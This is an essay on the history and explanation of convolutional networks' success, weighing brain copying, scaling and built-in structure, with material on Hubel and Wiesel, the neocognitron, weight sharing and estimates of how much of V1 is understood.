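# Does deep learning work because it copied the brain, or because it scales? Convolutional networks as the test case

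## The dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a network of many layers of simple units. It became famous through convolutional networks, which learned to name the objects in photographs. People usually date this to 2012, when an eight-layer convolutional network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. For 15.3 per cent of the images, none of AlexNet's five best guesses was right, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry (Seol, 2026, *The Giant Hippocampus*). Convolutional networks then dominated image recognition for years.

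The design of convolutional networks goes back to mid-twentieth-century recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Some people conclude that the networks work because they copy a part of the brain that neuroscientists already understood. On that view, networks won't master language, planning and other abilities until neuroscience has explained those too. Others think the biology matters little, and that a general learning method succeeded once it had enough data and computing power. A third, less well-known view is that the design suits images, and would suit them just as well if nobody had studied the visual cortex.

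### From the visual cortex to a network

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who made the cat recordings, found two main types of cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual field to which it responds. A simple cell responds to a light or dark bar at one place and one angle, and responds less as the bar turns away from that angle. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but it responds equally strongly to a bar at any of several nearby places. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, explains that Hubel and Wiesel inferred that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but have receptive fields in slightly different places.

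V1 is an early stage of the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising people, places and things. Quanta Magazine's *Deep Neural Networks Help to Explain Living Brains* traces this pathway from the eyes through a relay in the thalamus to V1, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A largely separate pathway handles motion and position. The simplest picture of the ventral stream is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass only from input to output, without loops. Real visual cortex also has loops, so Lindsay treats standard convolutional networks as models of only the first moments of seeing, before looping signals have had time to act.

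In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a program called the neocognitron out of these ideas. One layer of units imitated simple cells, the next imitated complex cells, and the pair repeated several times. Modern convolutional networks keep that alternation, and the operation at the heart of it is convolution. Take a grey image in which $x(i,j)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position:

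$$h_k(i,j)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{u=-2}^{2}\;\sum_{v=-2}^{2} w_k(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th filter, which is 5 by 5, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting grid of outputs, $h_k$, is called a feature map. If the filter has positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right, the map has high values wherever the image passes from light to dark. Higher layers apply the same operation to the feature maps below them, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to parts of objects. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) shortens the formula to $\sigma(W * h + b)$, where the star means convolution.

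The weights $w_k(u,v)$ in the formula do not depend on the position $(i,j)$. The network learns one set of weights and uses it at every position, which is called weight sharing. As a result, if an object moves three pixels to the right, its trace in the feature map also moves three pixels to the right (except at the borders). This property is called translation equivariance. In a locally connected network, each position has its own weights, $w_{k,i,j}(u,v)$, but each unit still receives input from only a small patch. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every pixel, again with its own weights.

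The difference is clear in a count for a 32 by 32 image that feeds 16 feature maps of the same size. The image has 1,024 pixels, and the maps have 16,384 units in total. The count leaves out biases and assumes a border of zeros around the image, so that units at the edge also have a full patch.

| Type of layer | Calculation | Weights, 32 by 32 image | Weights, 64 by 64 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | pixels × units | 16,777,216 | 268,435,456 |
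| Locally connected, 5 by 5 patches | units × 25 | 409,600 | 1,638,400 |
| Convolutional, 5 by 5 filters | maps × 25 | 400 | 400 |

For the smaller image, restricting each unit to a patch cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 41. Sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, gives the practical reason to care. As images grow, a fully connected network gains weights so fast that training takes too long and the network overfits, which means that it fits the accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones. The remedy, in the account of *Learning to Play*, takes after the visual cortex, where neurons respond to small regions. That is a good argument for local connections. But a cortex made of small receptive fields is so far a template only for a locally connected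 network, and in this count the larger saving comes from sharing. ("Template" will mean throughout the brain circuit from which people say a network design was copied.)

Pooling usually follows convolution and combines the outputs of neighbouring units so that small shifts of the image matter less. In max-pooling, the common version, the network divides each feature map into small blocks, perhaps 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. If an edge moves by one pixel and stays inside its block, the pooled output does not change. Pooling is the counterpart of the complex cell, which tolerates small changes in a bar's position. A classic convolutional network repeats convolution and pooling several times and finishes with a few fully connected layers, the last of which has one output for each category.

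None of this fixes the values of the weights. Networks of this kind get them by training with backpropagation. The network processes a labelled image, and a formula called the loss, $L$, measures how far its output lies from the right answer. The algorithm then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with other images. For a shared weight the contributions from all positions add up. If $a_k(i,j)$ is the quantity inside the brackets of the convolution formula, then

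$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k(u,v)}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\;x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

so an edge in the top left corner of one photograph improves the edge detector for the whole visual field. The neocognitron learned differently. Its weights changed through repeated exposure to unlabelled images, with no error signal travelling back through the layers. Backpropagation came to convolutional networks in 1989, when a small one learned to read handwritten digits, and on Lindsay's account such networks did not really take off for another 23 years.

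Scaling means enlarging the network, the training set and the amount of computation without changing the basic method. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, Sejnowski (2020) recalls that nobody in the 1980s knew how well neural networks would scale. They turned out to scale very well. Performance kept improving as engineers added layers, and the computation needed for training grew only in proportion to the number of weights, whereas many older AI algorithms became unmanageable as problems grew.

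### Three explanations

The view that convolutional networks succeed because they reproduce a brain circuit that was already understood is the copying explanation. Spelled out as an argument about AI in general, it has four premises:

1. Neuroscientists understood the feed-forward circuit for object recognition before engineers built successful networks.
2. Convolutional networks copy that circuit.
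3. The copying is the reason they work.
4. Other abilities have no understood template, and so must wait for neuroscience to supply one.

These claims can fail separately. Engineers might have copied a circuit that nobody understood well, or taken a few features from a well-understood circuit and ignored the rest. Showing that copying caused the success requires more than a resemblance, because a network can resemble the cortex and owe its success to something else. Extending the argument to other abilities also requires an assumption that the list leaves unstated, that copying is the only way to build them. One success by copying would show only that copying is one way to build an ability.

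According to the scaling explanation, convolutional networks succeed because a general learning method was given enough data and computing power. The natural evidence is that they triumphed only in 2012, although the layered design existed in 1980 and had been combined with the training method by 1989. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) attributes their success to large annotated datasets and to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Vision researchers had been sceptical with good reason, because rival programs called deformable part models, which represent an object as parts in a flexible arrangement, had done better on smaller datasets. The paper also attributes part of AlexNet's success to computational efficiency, including its shared features, and so does not credit scale alone.

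That leaves the structure explanation, which is that the networks succeed because their design builds in true facts about images, wherever the idea came from. Local connections fit the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same surface. Weight sharing fits the fact that a pattern that occurs in one place can occur in another, and a stack of layers fits the fact that objects have parts made of smaller parts. Researchers call what a design favours before any training its inductive bias. Suppose the pixels of every photograph in a dataset were scrambled by the same fixed rule. A fully connected network would learn as well from the scrambled pictures as from the originals, because its design takes no account of which pixels are neighbours, but the pictures would no longer have the structure that a convolutional network relies on.

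Seol, an independent researcher, gives the structure explanation. He attributes the efficiency of convolutional networks to an architecture that narrowed the range of possible solutions before training began, not to "a vague resemblance to the brain". He makes the same point as the table above by calculating that a layer of 3 by 3 filters that turns 64 feature maps into 64 new ones needs 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image.

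### Three questions that run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, even though answering any of them leaves the other two open. The questions are where the idea came from, why it works, and what follows for other abilities.

Sejnowski uses aviation to defend learning from nature, pointing out that the Wright brothers watched gliding birds closely and took from them ideas for practical wings. That is a fair claim about where the ideas came from. But a wing holds up an aeroplane because of how air flows around it, and it would do so equally well if its designer had worked from equations and never seen a bird. The origin of the ideas also doesn't settle what to do next, since someone who learned about wings from birds may or may not have anything to learn from them about engines.

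*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* makes this distinction for convolutional networks. The cortex originally motivated their inductive bias, but the modern justification is statistical and rests on translation equivariance and parameter sharing. On this account, the idea came from the visual cortex, but the networks work because of the structure of images. Seol also credits their success to their fit with images, yet he wants future AI systems to consist of separate modules modelled on different brain regions, because he takes the anatomy of those regions as evidence about the structure each task requires. These two views are consistent, so a simple division into supporters and opponents of neuroscience would miss his position.

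*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives a more cautious history, listing signal processing and gradient-based optimisation alongside Hubel and Wiesel's work as influences on convolutional networks. On this account, biology helped researchers identify useful motifs, but they did not derive the whole method from it.

### Who credits the brain

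The best-known case for neuroscience comes from Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. They argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence work, so it makes sense to study the one working example, the brain. They write that recordings from single cells in V1 "directly inspired" three operations in convolutional networks: non-linear responses, divisive normalisation (scaling a unit's response by the activity of its neighbours) and max-pooling. They do not include weight sharing in that list. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and they also value neuroscience as a check on methods that engineers have already invented.

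Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) go somewhat further in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. Their account of the origin carries some weight because the 27 authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. They write that Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired convolutional networks. They also report growing doubt among AI researchers that scaling up current approaches will be enough, and think it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence. Sejnowski, another of the 27, says that convolutional networks have exploited the circuits of visual cortex, and expects other brain regions to supply further ideas. The story is now common among neuroscientists. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, a study of the fruit fly, traces the deep learning revolution back to cortical wiring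 diagrams of the 1960s.

None of these authors asserts all four premises. The copying explanation is the most extreme version of the credit they give to the visual cortex. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, comes closest to the fourth premise. It says that most breakthroughs in AI were "somewhat inspired" by the brain, and that failed attempts to borrow from the brain often reflect limits in what neuroscientists understand. That may be true, but it is hard to test. If a successful borrowing counts as evidence for copying and a failed one shows only that neuroscience is incomplete, no result can count against copying. A fair test needs someone to say beforehand which features of the brain matter and what they should improve.

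Gershman (2024) questions the historical credit given to neuroscience. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

### Sutton, Brooks and the word "only"

The sharpest exchange over what to learn from convolutional networks took place in March 2019 and hardly touched on the visual cortex. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI and found the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the handcrafted one. In chess, massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of specialists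 who had encoded human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton's last example is computer vision. Early researchers thought of vision as a search for edges, for generalised cylinders (simple solid shapes from which a program could assemble objects) or for SIFT features (handcrafted descriptions of small image patches). Sutton writes that all this is now discarded and that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". He concludes that AI designers should build in methods that can discover structure, chiefly search and learning, rather than the structure they have already found.

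Brooks, a longtime roboticist, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, using the same networks as his first counterexample. Their "very essence", he wrote, is a front end that people designed to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He added that the networks of the day suffered from what their designers had left out. Human vision has colour constancy, the ability to see the same surface colour under different light. Brooks blamed its absence for a case in which a network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. He rejected the reply that bigger training sets would fix such errors, because assembling and labelling those sets is also human work. He thought a fair comparison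 should count all the resources each approach uses, including both human ingenuity and electricity.

Brooks is more accurate about what a convolutional network contains. Sutton's word "only" understates the role of convolution, which is itself human knowledge about space and reduced 16,777,216 weights to 400 in the example above. Convolution even falls under Sutton's own warning against building in simple ways of thinking about space and symmetries. Still, the trend that Sutton describes is real. A convolutional network contains much less handcrafted knowledge about vision than a program built on edges and cylinders, and it performs much better. Others in the field accept his reading. According to a 2026 essay on three-dimensional vision from Brown University, the bitter lesson has been true of computer vision for some time. Brooks and Sutton disagree about whether the remaining knowledge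 is essential or will eventually be removed too. Engineers can test this by removing convolution and adding data.

Neither Brooks nor Sutton defends the copying explanation in this exchange. Brooks credits human designers who understood something about images, which is the structure explanation. Sutton criticizes people who build in how they think they think, which comes from introspection rather than from electrode recordings in a cat's cortex. His argument therefore does not directly refute copying, though people understandably read it that way. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) notes that Sutton's essay seems to make insights from theoretical neuroscience, among other fields, useless for progress in AI.

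### What each explanation predicts

AlexNet's success in 2012 does not show which explanation is right, because the network combined a design with roots in the visual cortex, filters that suit images, over a million training pictures and fast chips. Useful evidence has to separate their effects. A feature that helps the network but is missing from the cortex would be evidence against the copying explanation. So would a feature of the cortex that does not help the network when engineers add it.

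A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches should exchange information, so it starts with much less built-in knowledge of which parts of an image are next to each other than a convolutional network does. Neural predictivity is how much of the variation in recorded brain responses can be predicted from a network's internal activity. High neural predictivity could be evidence of copying, but a brain and a network that solve the same problem on the same images might also come to resemble each other without it.

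The table lists what each explanation, in its plain form, would lead us to expect. It lists no prediction where an explanation implies nothing in particular.

| Evidence | Copying explanation | Scaling explanation | Structure explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inventors took from the brain | The features that matter most came from physiology | Nothing in particular; data and chips set the date of success | Nothing in particular; the useful features fit images, whatever their source |
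| Knowledge of the visual cortex at the time | Good enough to build from | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular |
| Mathematical proofs | Nothing in particular | Any advantage of convolution fades as examples multiply | Local connections and shared weights reduce the examples needed on image-like tasks |
| The same design with more data and computing power | Modest gains, since the circuit does the work | Large and continuing gains | Gains, with the better-fitting design ahead at equal data |
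| Vision transformers and other networks without convolution | They stay behind | They catch up or overtake, given enough data | They need more data, or must learn the same structure for themselves |
| Brain recordings and human errors | Close matches, which come from the copied design | Matches, if any, come from training | Matches arise where brain and network face the same problem |
| Closer copies of the brain | Better performance | Little gain that more data would not also bring | Gains only where the added feature fits the task |
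| Abilities other than vision | Little progress until neuroscience supplies a template | Progress with general methods, data and computing power | Convolution helps where data have local, repeated patterns, and other data need other designs |
| Past forecasts | Those that tied progress to neuroscience did well | Those that tied progress to computing power did well | Those that asked whether a design suited its task did well |

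## What the inventors took from the brain

If convolutional networks copy a brain circuit, the features that make them work should appear in the physiology that came before them. The research runs from recordings in cats, published in 1959 and 1962, through the neocognitron of 1980 to two handwriting networks of 1989. Most of the features do appear in the physiology, some as observations and some as guesses, but weight sharing does not.

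### Recordings and conjectures

For *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in V1 while shining spots of light on the retinas of lightly anaesthetised cats. Hubel already knew that most cortical cells hardly responded to light covering most of the visual field but often responded briskly to a small spot in the right place, so local receptive fields were an observation from the start.

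Hubel and Wiesel named the two cell types in their longer study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), where they classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex. Light increased a simple cell's firing in some regions of its receptive field and suppressed it in others, and the boundaries between these regions were straight and parallel. Filling a whole region with light changed the firing more than a small spot did, and lighting both kinds of region at once produced little or no response. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map made with small spots to predict roughly how the cell would respond to any other shape. This behavior is close to that of a filter with positive and negative weights. The cells' responses also depended on angle. For cells that responded best to a narrow slit of light, turning the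 slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish the response.

Complex cells could not be mapped this way. One did not respond to round spots of any size but did respond to a horizontal slit at almost any height within a field 3 degrees across. It fired when the slit appeared in the lower half of the field and when the slit disappeared from the upper half. Hubel and Wiesel kept finding new varieties and warned that their list was probably far from complete. They had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and thought some might prove complex on closer study.

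An electrode of this kind shows what a cell responds to but not which other cells supply its input, so Hubel and Wiesel had to infer the wiring. In *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, a 2021 post on the blog xcorr, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains that they hypothesised that a simple cell adds up signals from the right set of cells in the thalamus and fires if the total passes a threshold. A complex cell, in their hypothesis, pools simple cells with similar tuning. They later suggested that the same pattern repeats further up, producing what they called hypercomplex cells. These conjectures include the idea of a hierarchy and the idea that pooling explains the complex cell's tolerance.

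### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980) based the network in *Neocognitron* on this conjectured hierarchy, though he knew the hierarchy was partly wrong. Other physiologists had found direct connections from the thalamus to complex cells, bypassing the simple cells. Fukushima replied that the hierarchy might still describe the main stream of information. He also extended it beyond the hypercomplex cells, the highest that Hubel and Wiesel had described. Other researchers had found cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that responded to triangles, or to the silhouette of a monkey's hand, almost regardless of position, and Fukushima guessed that the same two-step pattern continued up to them.

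His network had a 16 by 16 grid of inputs followed by three pairs of layers. In each pair, a layer of S-cells (after "simple") fed a layer of C-cells (after "complex"). Every layer contained 24 "cell-planes", which are what engineers now call feature maps. The planes shrank from 16 by 16 cells in the first S-layer to a single cell each in the last C-layer. Leaving out the sum over planes, the output of an S-cell at position $n$ was

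$$u(n)=r\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1+e(n)}{1+h(n)}-1\right),\qquad e(n)=\sum_{v}a(v)\,y(n+v)$$

where $y$ is the activity of the layer below, $e$ is the total excitation from a small patch, $h$ is inhibition from the same patch and $r$ is a constant that helps to set how selective the cell is. Since the fraction minus one equals $(e-h)/(1+h)$, the cell stays silent unless excitation exceeds inhibition. The weight $a(v)$ does not depend on the position $n$. That is weight sharing, and this is where it enters the story.

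A C-cell received fixed connections from a group of S-cells in one plane and responded strongly if at least one of them did. It therefore kept responding when a pattern moved slightly and activated a different S-cell in the group.

Fukushima had to use the learning rule to make all the S-cells in a plane change in the same way. Each time the network saw a pattern, the S-cells competed, and at most one cell in each plane won. The winner strengthened its connections to active inputs, and every other cell in the plane received the same changes, whatever its own patch of the image contained. After 20 presentations each of the digits 0 to 4, each digit activated a different C-cell in the last layer, wherever the digit lay and even if it was somewhat distorted. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning, and Fukushima's computer lacked the memory for more planes.

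Fukushima cited no recording of cells that share their weights. Weight sharing had a clear practical motive, because his earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. He called the rule a hypothesis about biology and wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses follow it as they change, or what mechanism would let them. As support, he cited an experiment on fish and amphibians. If a surgeon removes half of the tectum, the part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye, the regenerating nerve fibres squeeze an orderly map of the whole retina onto the remaining half. This is good evidence that nerve fibres can find their proper places, but weak evidence for weight sharing, because an orderly map shows where each cell's input comes from but not whether cells in different places weigh their inputs alike.

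### Telling a T from a C

Weight sharing has another source, a shape-recognition problem. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter that did much to popularise backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network to tell a T from a C at any position and in any of four orientations. Each letter consisted of five squares. Both letters have the same set of distances between pairs of squares, so a network has to consider at least three squares at once to tell them apart.

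The hidden units (those between input and output) formed a grid, and each took input from a 3 by 3 patch. Rumelhart and colleagues forced all the units to have the same weights so that learning would not depend on where a letter appeared. They added up the weight changes calculated for each unit and applied the total to every unit, as in the gradient formula of the previous section.

In one run the network learned a filter with +2 in the centre and −1 in each of the eight surrounding squares. When the foot of a T's stem is in the centre, only one other square of the letter falls within the patch, so the total is +1. When the tip of a C is in the centre, two other squares of the letter fall within the patch, so the total is 0. Cells in the retina and thalamus also have a centre and surround with opposite effects, but nobody had built that pattern into the network. The network learned it from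 the task, which made it an early example of why resemblance to the brain doesn't prove copying.

In a footnote to the chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues credited Fukushima and 1985 work involving Sejnowski and Hinton with a similar procedure, but they did not say whether they got the idea from Fukushima. Either way, the idea traces back to a postulate in a computer model and a puzzle about letters, neither of which was based on a recording from a brain.

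### The networks of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on 7,291 images of digits from American envelopes and tested it on another 2,007. Each image was 16 by 16 pixels. The first layer had 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units. Each unit took its input from a 5 by 5 pixel patch, and the patches of neighbouring units were two pixels apart. The second layer had 12 maps of 4 by 4 units, which combined patches from eight of the first-layer maps. After that came 30 fully connected units and ten outputs, one for each digit.

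The two convolutional layers had 58,560 connections, controlled by only 3,660 adjustable numbers. Of those, 960 were biases, one for each unit. The network misclassified 5.0 per cent of the test digits, while a fully connected network with 40 hidden units misclassified 8.1 per cent. In a comparison of five designs that LeCun published separately that year, the constrained ones also did better.

LeCun and colleagues justified this design with arguments about images. Earlier work on pattern recognition had shown the value of detecting local features and combining them. A feature that matters in one place is likely to matter in another, so the units in a map should share their weights, a technique they credited to the T–C work. They cited Fukushima on a different point, that a network can discard some information about position but must keep the rest for the next layer. They brought up biology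 when they examined the trained network and remarked that some of its filters looked like detectors known from biological vision. The network had learned those filters by training on digits, so here too the resemblance resulted from training and was not designed in.

This first network had no pooling layer and lost resolution only because its patches were two pixels apart. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) added a pooling layer after each layer of feature maps, averaging blocks of 2 by 2 units. They called the result "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", apart from the training method. They cited a paper by Fukushima and Miyake but no work on physiology.

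The 1989 networks kept the neocognitron's local patches, feature maps, shared weights and falling resolution. They dropped its separate inhibitory cells and the competition between S-cells, and they learned by backpropagation. They also replaced Fukushima's threshold, which set negative values to zero, with a smooth S-shaped function that can take negative values, because engineers believed that networks learn faster with symmetric functions of this kind. Modern networks have gone back to setting negative values to zero.

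| Component | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Conjectured | Physiologists inferred the order of cell types from their responses; the neocognitron extended it upwards |
| Local receptive fields | Observed | Recordings from single cells in V1 |
| Thresholding | Observed in neurons; its role in simple cells conjectured | Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate; the 1989 networks did without it |
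| Pooling | Tolerance to position observed; pooling as its cause conjectured | Responses of complex cells |
| Feature maps | Orderly maps of the retina observed; complete grids of identical detectors brought in by modellers | The neocognitron's cell-planes |
| Weight sharing | Brought in from modelling and engineering | A hypothesis in the neocognitron, then the T–C problem |
| Backpropagation | Brought in from engineering | The chain rule applied to a measure of error |

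### Does the cortex share weights?

Gershman argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that weight sharing contradicted what physiologists had already found. In a convolutional layer, the receptive fields within a map are shifted copies of one another. The fields in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings varied greatly. Some had long narrow centres and others large ones, many had unequal flanks, and their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees. Of 45 cells, 36 responded through only one eye and nine through either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel added that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, a finding that Fukushima did not cite. Gershman concludes that convolutional networks were "undoubtedly inspired" by the visual system but were built on assumptions that conflicted with the data from the beginning. Those assumptions proved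 very useful in practice because they allowed the weights to be shared.

The variety of receptive fields reported in 1959 is compatible with weight sharing, because a network has many feature maps and each can hold a different kind of field. Fukushima's network had 24 in every layer. If a layer had one map for each layout and angle, an electrode would record much the same mixture that Hubel and Wiesel found. The 1974 finding is harder to reconcile with sharing because it ties the size of a field to its position. Unlike the cortex, a convolutional layer applies every filter everywhere, including the fine ones at the edge of the image. Gershman is therefore right that weight sharing fails as a description of V1.

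In 2021 Mineault made a similar claim on Twitter, that early visual processing is nothing like a convolutional network. Several researchers objected, including LeCun and Lindsay, and Mineault collected their replies along with his own second thoughts. "Weight sharing" can refer to an outcome, in which cells in different places have similar weights, or to a procedure, in which whatever one cell learns is copied to all the others. Nobody in the exchange proposed how the brain could do this copying. They disagreed about whether it could reach the same outcome some other way.

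Orderly maps are one possible way for the brain to form a rough feature map. Chemical gradients guide nerve fibres during development so that they keep the retina's arrangement through the thalamus to V1 and beyond. Long sideways connections take more resources, so a cortical cell mostly receives signals from nearby fibres, which gives it a local receptive field. In a 2004 model, Dario Ringach showed that sparse, local connections of this kind can produce simple cells. If the connections are random, any given cell will have similarly tuned counterparts elsewhere in the visual field, and together they form the feature map.

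Blake Richards suggested that experience could then refine it. Suppose the cells at each position $p$ adjust their weights to suit the patches of image that fall there, without labels and without any contact with cells elsewhere. They settle near

$$w_p=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\big[\ell(w,x)\big]$$

where $D_p$ is the distribution of patches at position $p$ and $\ell$ measures how badly the weights suit a patch. If $D_p$ is the same everywhere, every position faces the same problem and can arrive at the same solutions. In effect the images do the sharing. LeCun added that unsupervised learning could produce feature maps with unshared weights, and Mineault agrees that weight sharing matters most when data are scarce, as they were in 1989.

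Learning a filter separately at each position takes more experience. In the first layer of LeCun's zip-code network, each filter was shared across 64 positions, so one pass through the 7,291 training digits gave it 466,624 patches to learn from. Without sharing, each position would have had only 7,291. Months of seeing may give an animal enough examples to learn this way, but a few thousand digits were not enough for the network.

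Richards's argument also depends on $D_p$ being uniform, and over large distances it isn't. The ground looks different from the sky, hands tend to appear in the lower half of the visual field, and people turn their eyes towards faces. Dileep George and Mineault both objected that features learned from natural images without weight sharing would vary a good deal from place to place. The eye also varies, with its finest resolution and no blue-sensitive cones at the centre of gaze. Mineault concludes that weight sharing is a crude approximation to the layout of early visual cortex. It works well for recognising objects a little way from the centre of gaze, where experimenters have made most of their measurements, and less well across the whole visual field.

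This is a fair defence of convolutional networks as models of the brain, since every model simplifies, but it gives less support to the idea that they work because they copied the brain. If the cortex has nearly shared weights, it gets them through growth and long experience. Nobody had worked that out by 1980, so Fukushima could not have copied it. The engineers built weight sharing into their networks by hand, for their own reasons.

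### Later accounts of the origin

The inventors acknowledged the brain's influence more warmly over time. In lecture slides, LeCun (2010) credited Hubel and Wiesel with the "old idea" that simple cells detect local features and complex cells pool them within a neighbourhood. In 2015 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a review for *Nature* that the convolutional and pooling layers were directly inspired by simple and complex cells.

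The documents support the 2015 sentence on pooling, with Fukushima as the intermediary, but only half of it on convolution. A convolutional layer combines local patches with shared weights, and simple cells suggested only the patches. LeCun had earlier given a different source for the shared weights. LeCun and Bengio's *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* again traced them to the 1986 chapter, and justified them on the grounds that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in the rest. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) introduced convolutional networks as a design for coping with the variability of two-dimensional shapes. None of this makes the 2015 sentence false, since people can take an idea from one field and justify it in the terms of another, and LeCun knew the neocognitron well.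 But a reader who has only that sentence would naturally assume that the whole convolutional layer came from the cortex.

Lindsay goes further, concluding from AlexNet that the basic features neuroscientists had found could support vision, given suitable learning algorithms and data. AlexNet did show that a network with those features could recognise objects. But it also used weight sharing, which neuroscientists had not found, so its success cannot be credited to those features alone.

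The second premise of the copying explanation, that convolutional networks copy the brain's circuit, is therefore true only if "copying" is defined loosely. The networks detect local features, tolerate small shifts and repeat these two steps, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed. But that proposal did not include weight sharing, which saved far more weights than local patches did in the earlier count. If copying has to include weight sharing, the premise is false, because nobody had found weight sharing in the brain. Fukushima adopted it as a hypothesis, and LeCun and his colleagues credited it to the T–C work.

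## How well the visual cortex was understood

The first premise of the copying explanation is that neuroscientists understood the circuit for object recognition before engineers built successful networks, and that this circuit is feed-forward. Most of the evidence on either point dates from the 1990s or later, so nobody could have known as much about the circuit as this evidence shows when Fukushima built the neocognitron in 1980.

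### Estimating the understood share of V1

V1, where Hubel and Wiesel made their recordings, should have been the best-understood part of the visual cortex. In his 2004 slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimated how much of V1's function neuroscientists could account for. He multiplied the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled by the share of the variation in those neurons' responses that existing models explained. He and David Field published the argument as a paper in 2005.

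The first fraction is low because an experimenter hunting for cells with an electrode tends to find the conspicuous ones. Olshausen put the neurons missed because their electrical signals are small at 5 to 10 per cent, and those missed because they don't respond to the stimuli on offer at another 5 to 10 per cent. Neurons that rarely fire made up by far the largest group, at 50 to 60 per cent. This last figure rests partly on the brain's energy budget. Spikes are expensive, and the energy available allows cortical neurons an average of only about one per second, yet many published studies report much higher rates even when nothing is stimulating the cell. Suppose, as the slides do, that firing rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$. The share of neurons that fire faster than some threshold $\theta$ is then

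$$P(\text{rate}>\theta)=e^{-\theta/\mu}$$

If the mean firing rate is one spike per second, an experimenter who overlooks every cell firing below 0.8 spikes per second misses 55 per cent of cells. If the three kinds of loss are independent, between 32 and 45 per cent of neurons remain. Olshausen settled on 40 per cent and called that estimate generous.

For the second fraction he used 0.3 to 0.4, from studies of how well models predict responses to natural scenes. The product is

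$$0.4\times(0.3\ \text{to}\ 0.4)=0.12\ \text{to}\ 0.16$$

which leaves about 85 per cent of V1's function unexplained.

Olshausen also presented recordings he and colleagues had made from anaesthetised cats during film clips. The group mapped each cell's receptive field with an artificial pattern, then used the map to predict the cell's response to the film. In the cells presented, the correlation between prediction and response ranged from 0.03 to 0.79 and was usually below 0.5, which means the predictions usually explained less than a quarter of the variation. The fit was this weak even though the group had adjusted four of the model's parameters to match each cell's response to the same film. The model left out normalisation by neighbouring cells, so a fuller model might have done better.

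The 85 per cent figure is rough. Multiplying the fractions assumes that neuroscientists knew nothing about the neurons they had missed, although some of those may behave like the sampled ones. Variation explained is also an imperfect measure of function, since a model can get the size of a response wrong and still be right about what the cell detects. But even if every missed neuron behaved exactly like the sampled ones, raising the first fraction to 1, models would still explain only 30 to 40 per cent of the variation.

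### What the standard models could predict

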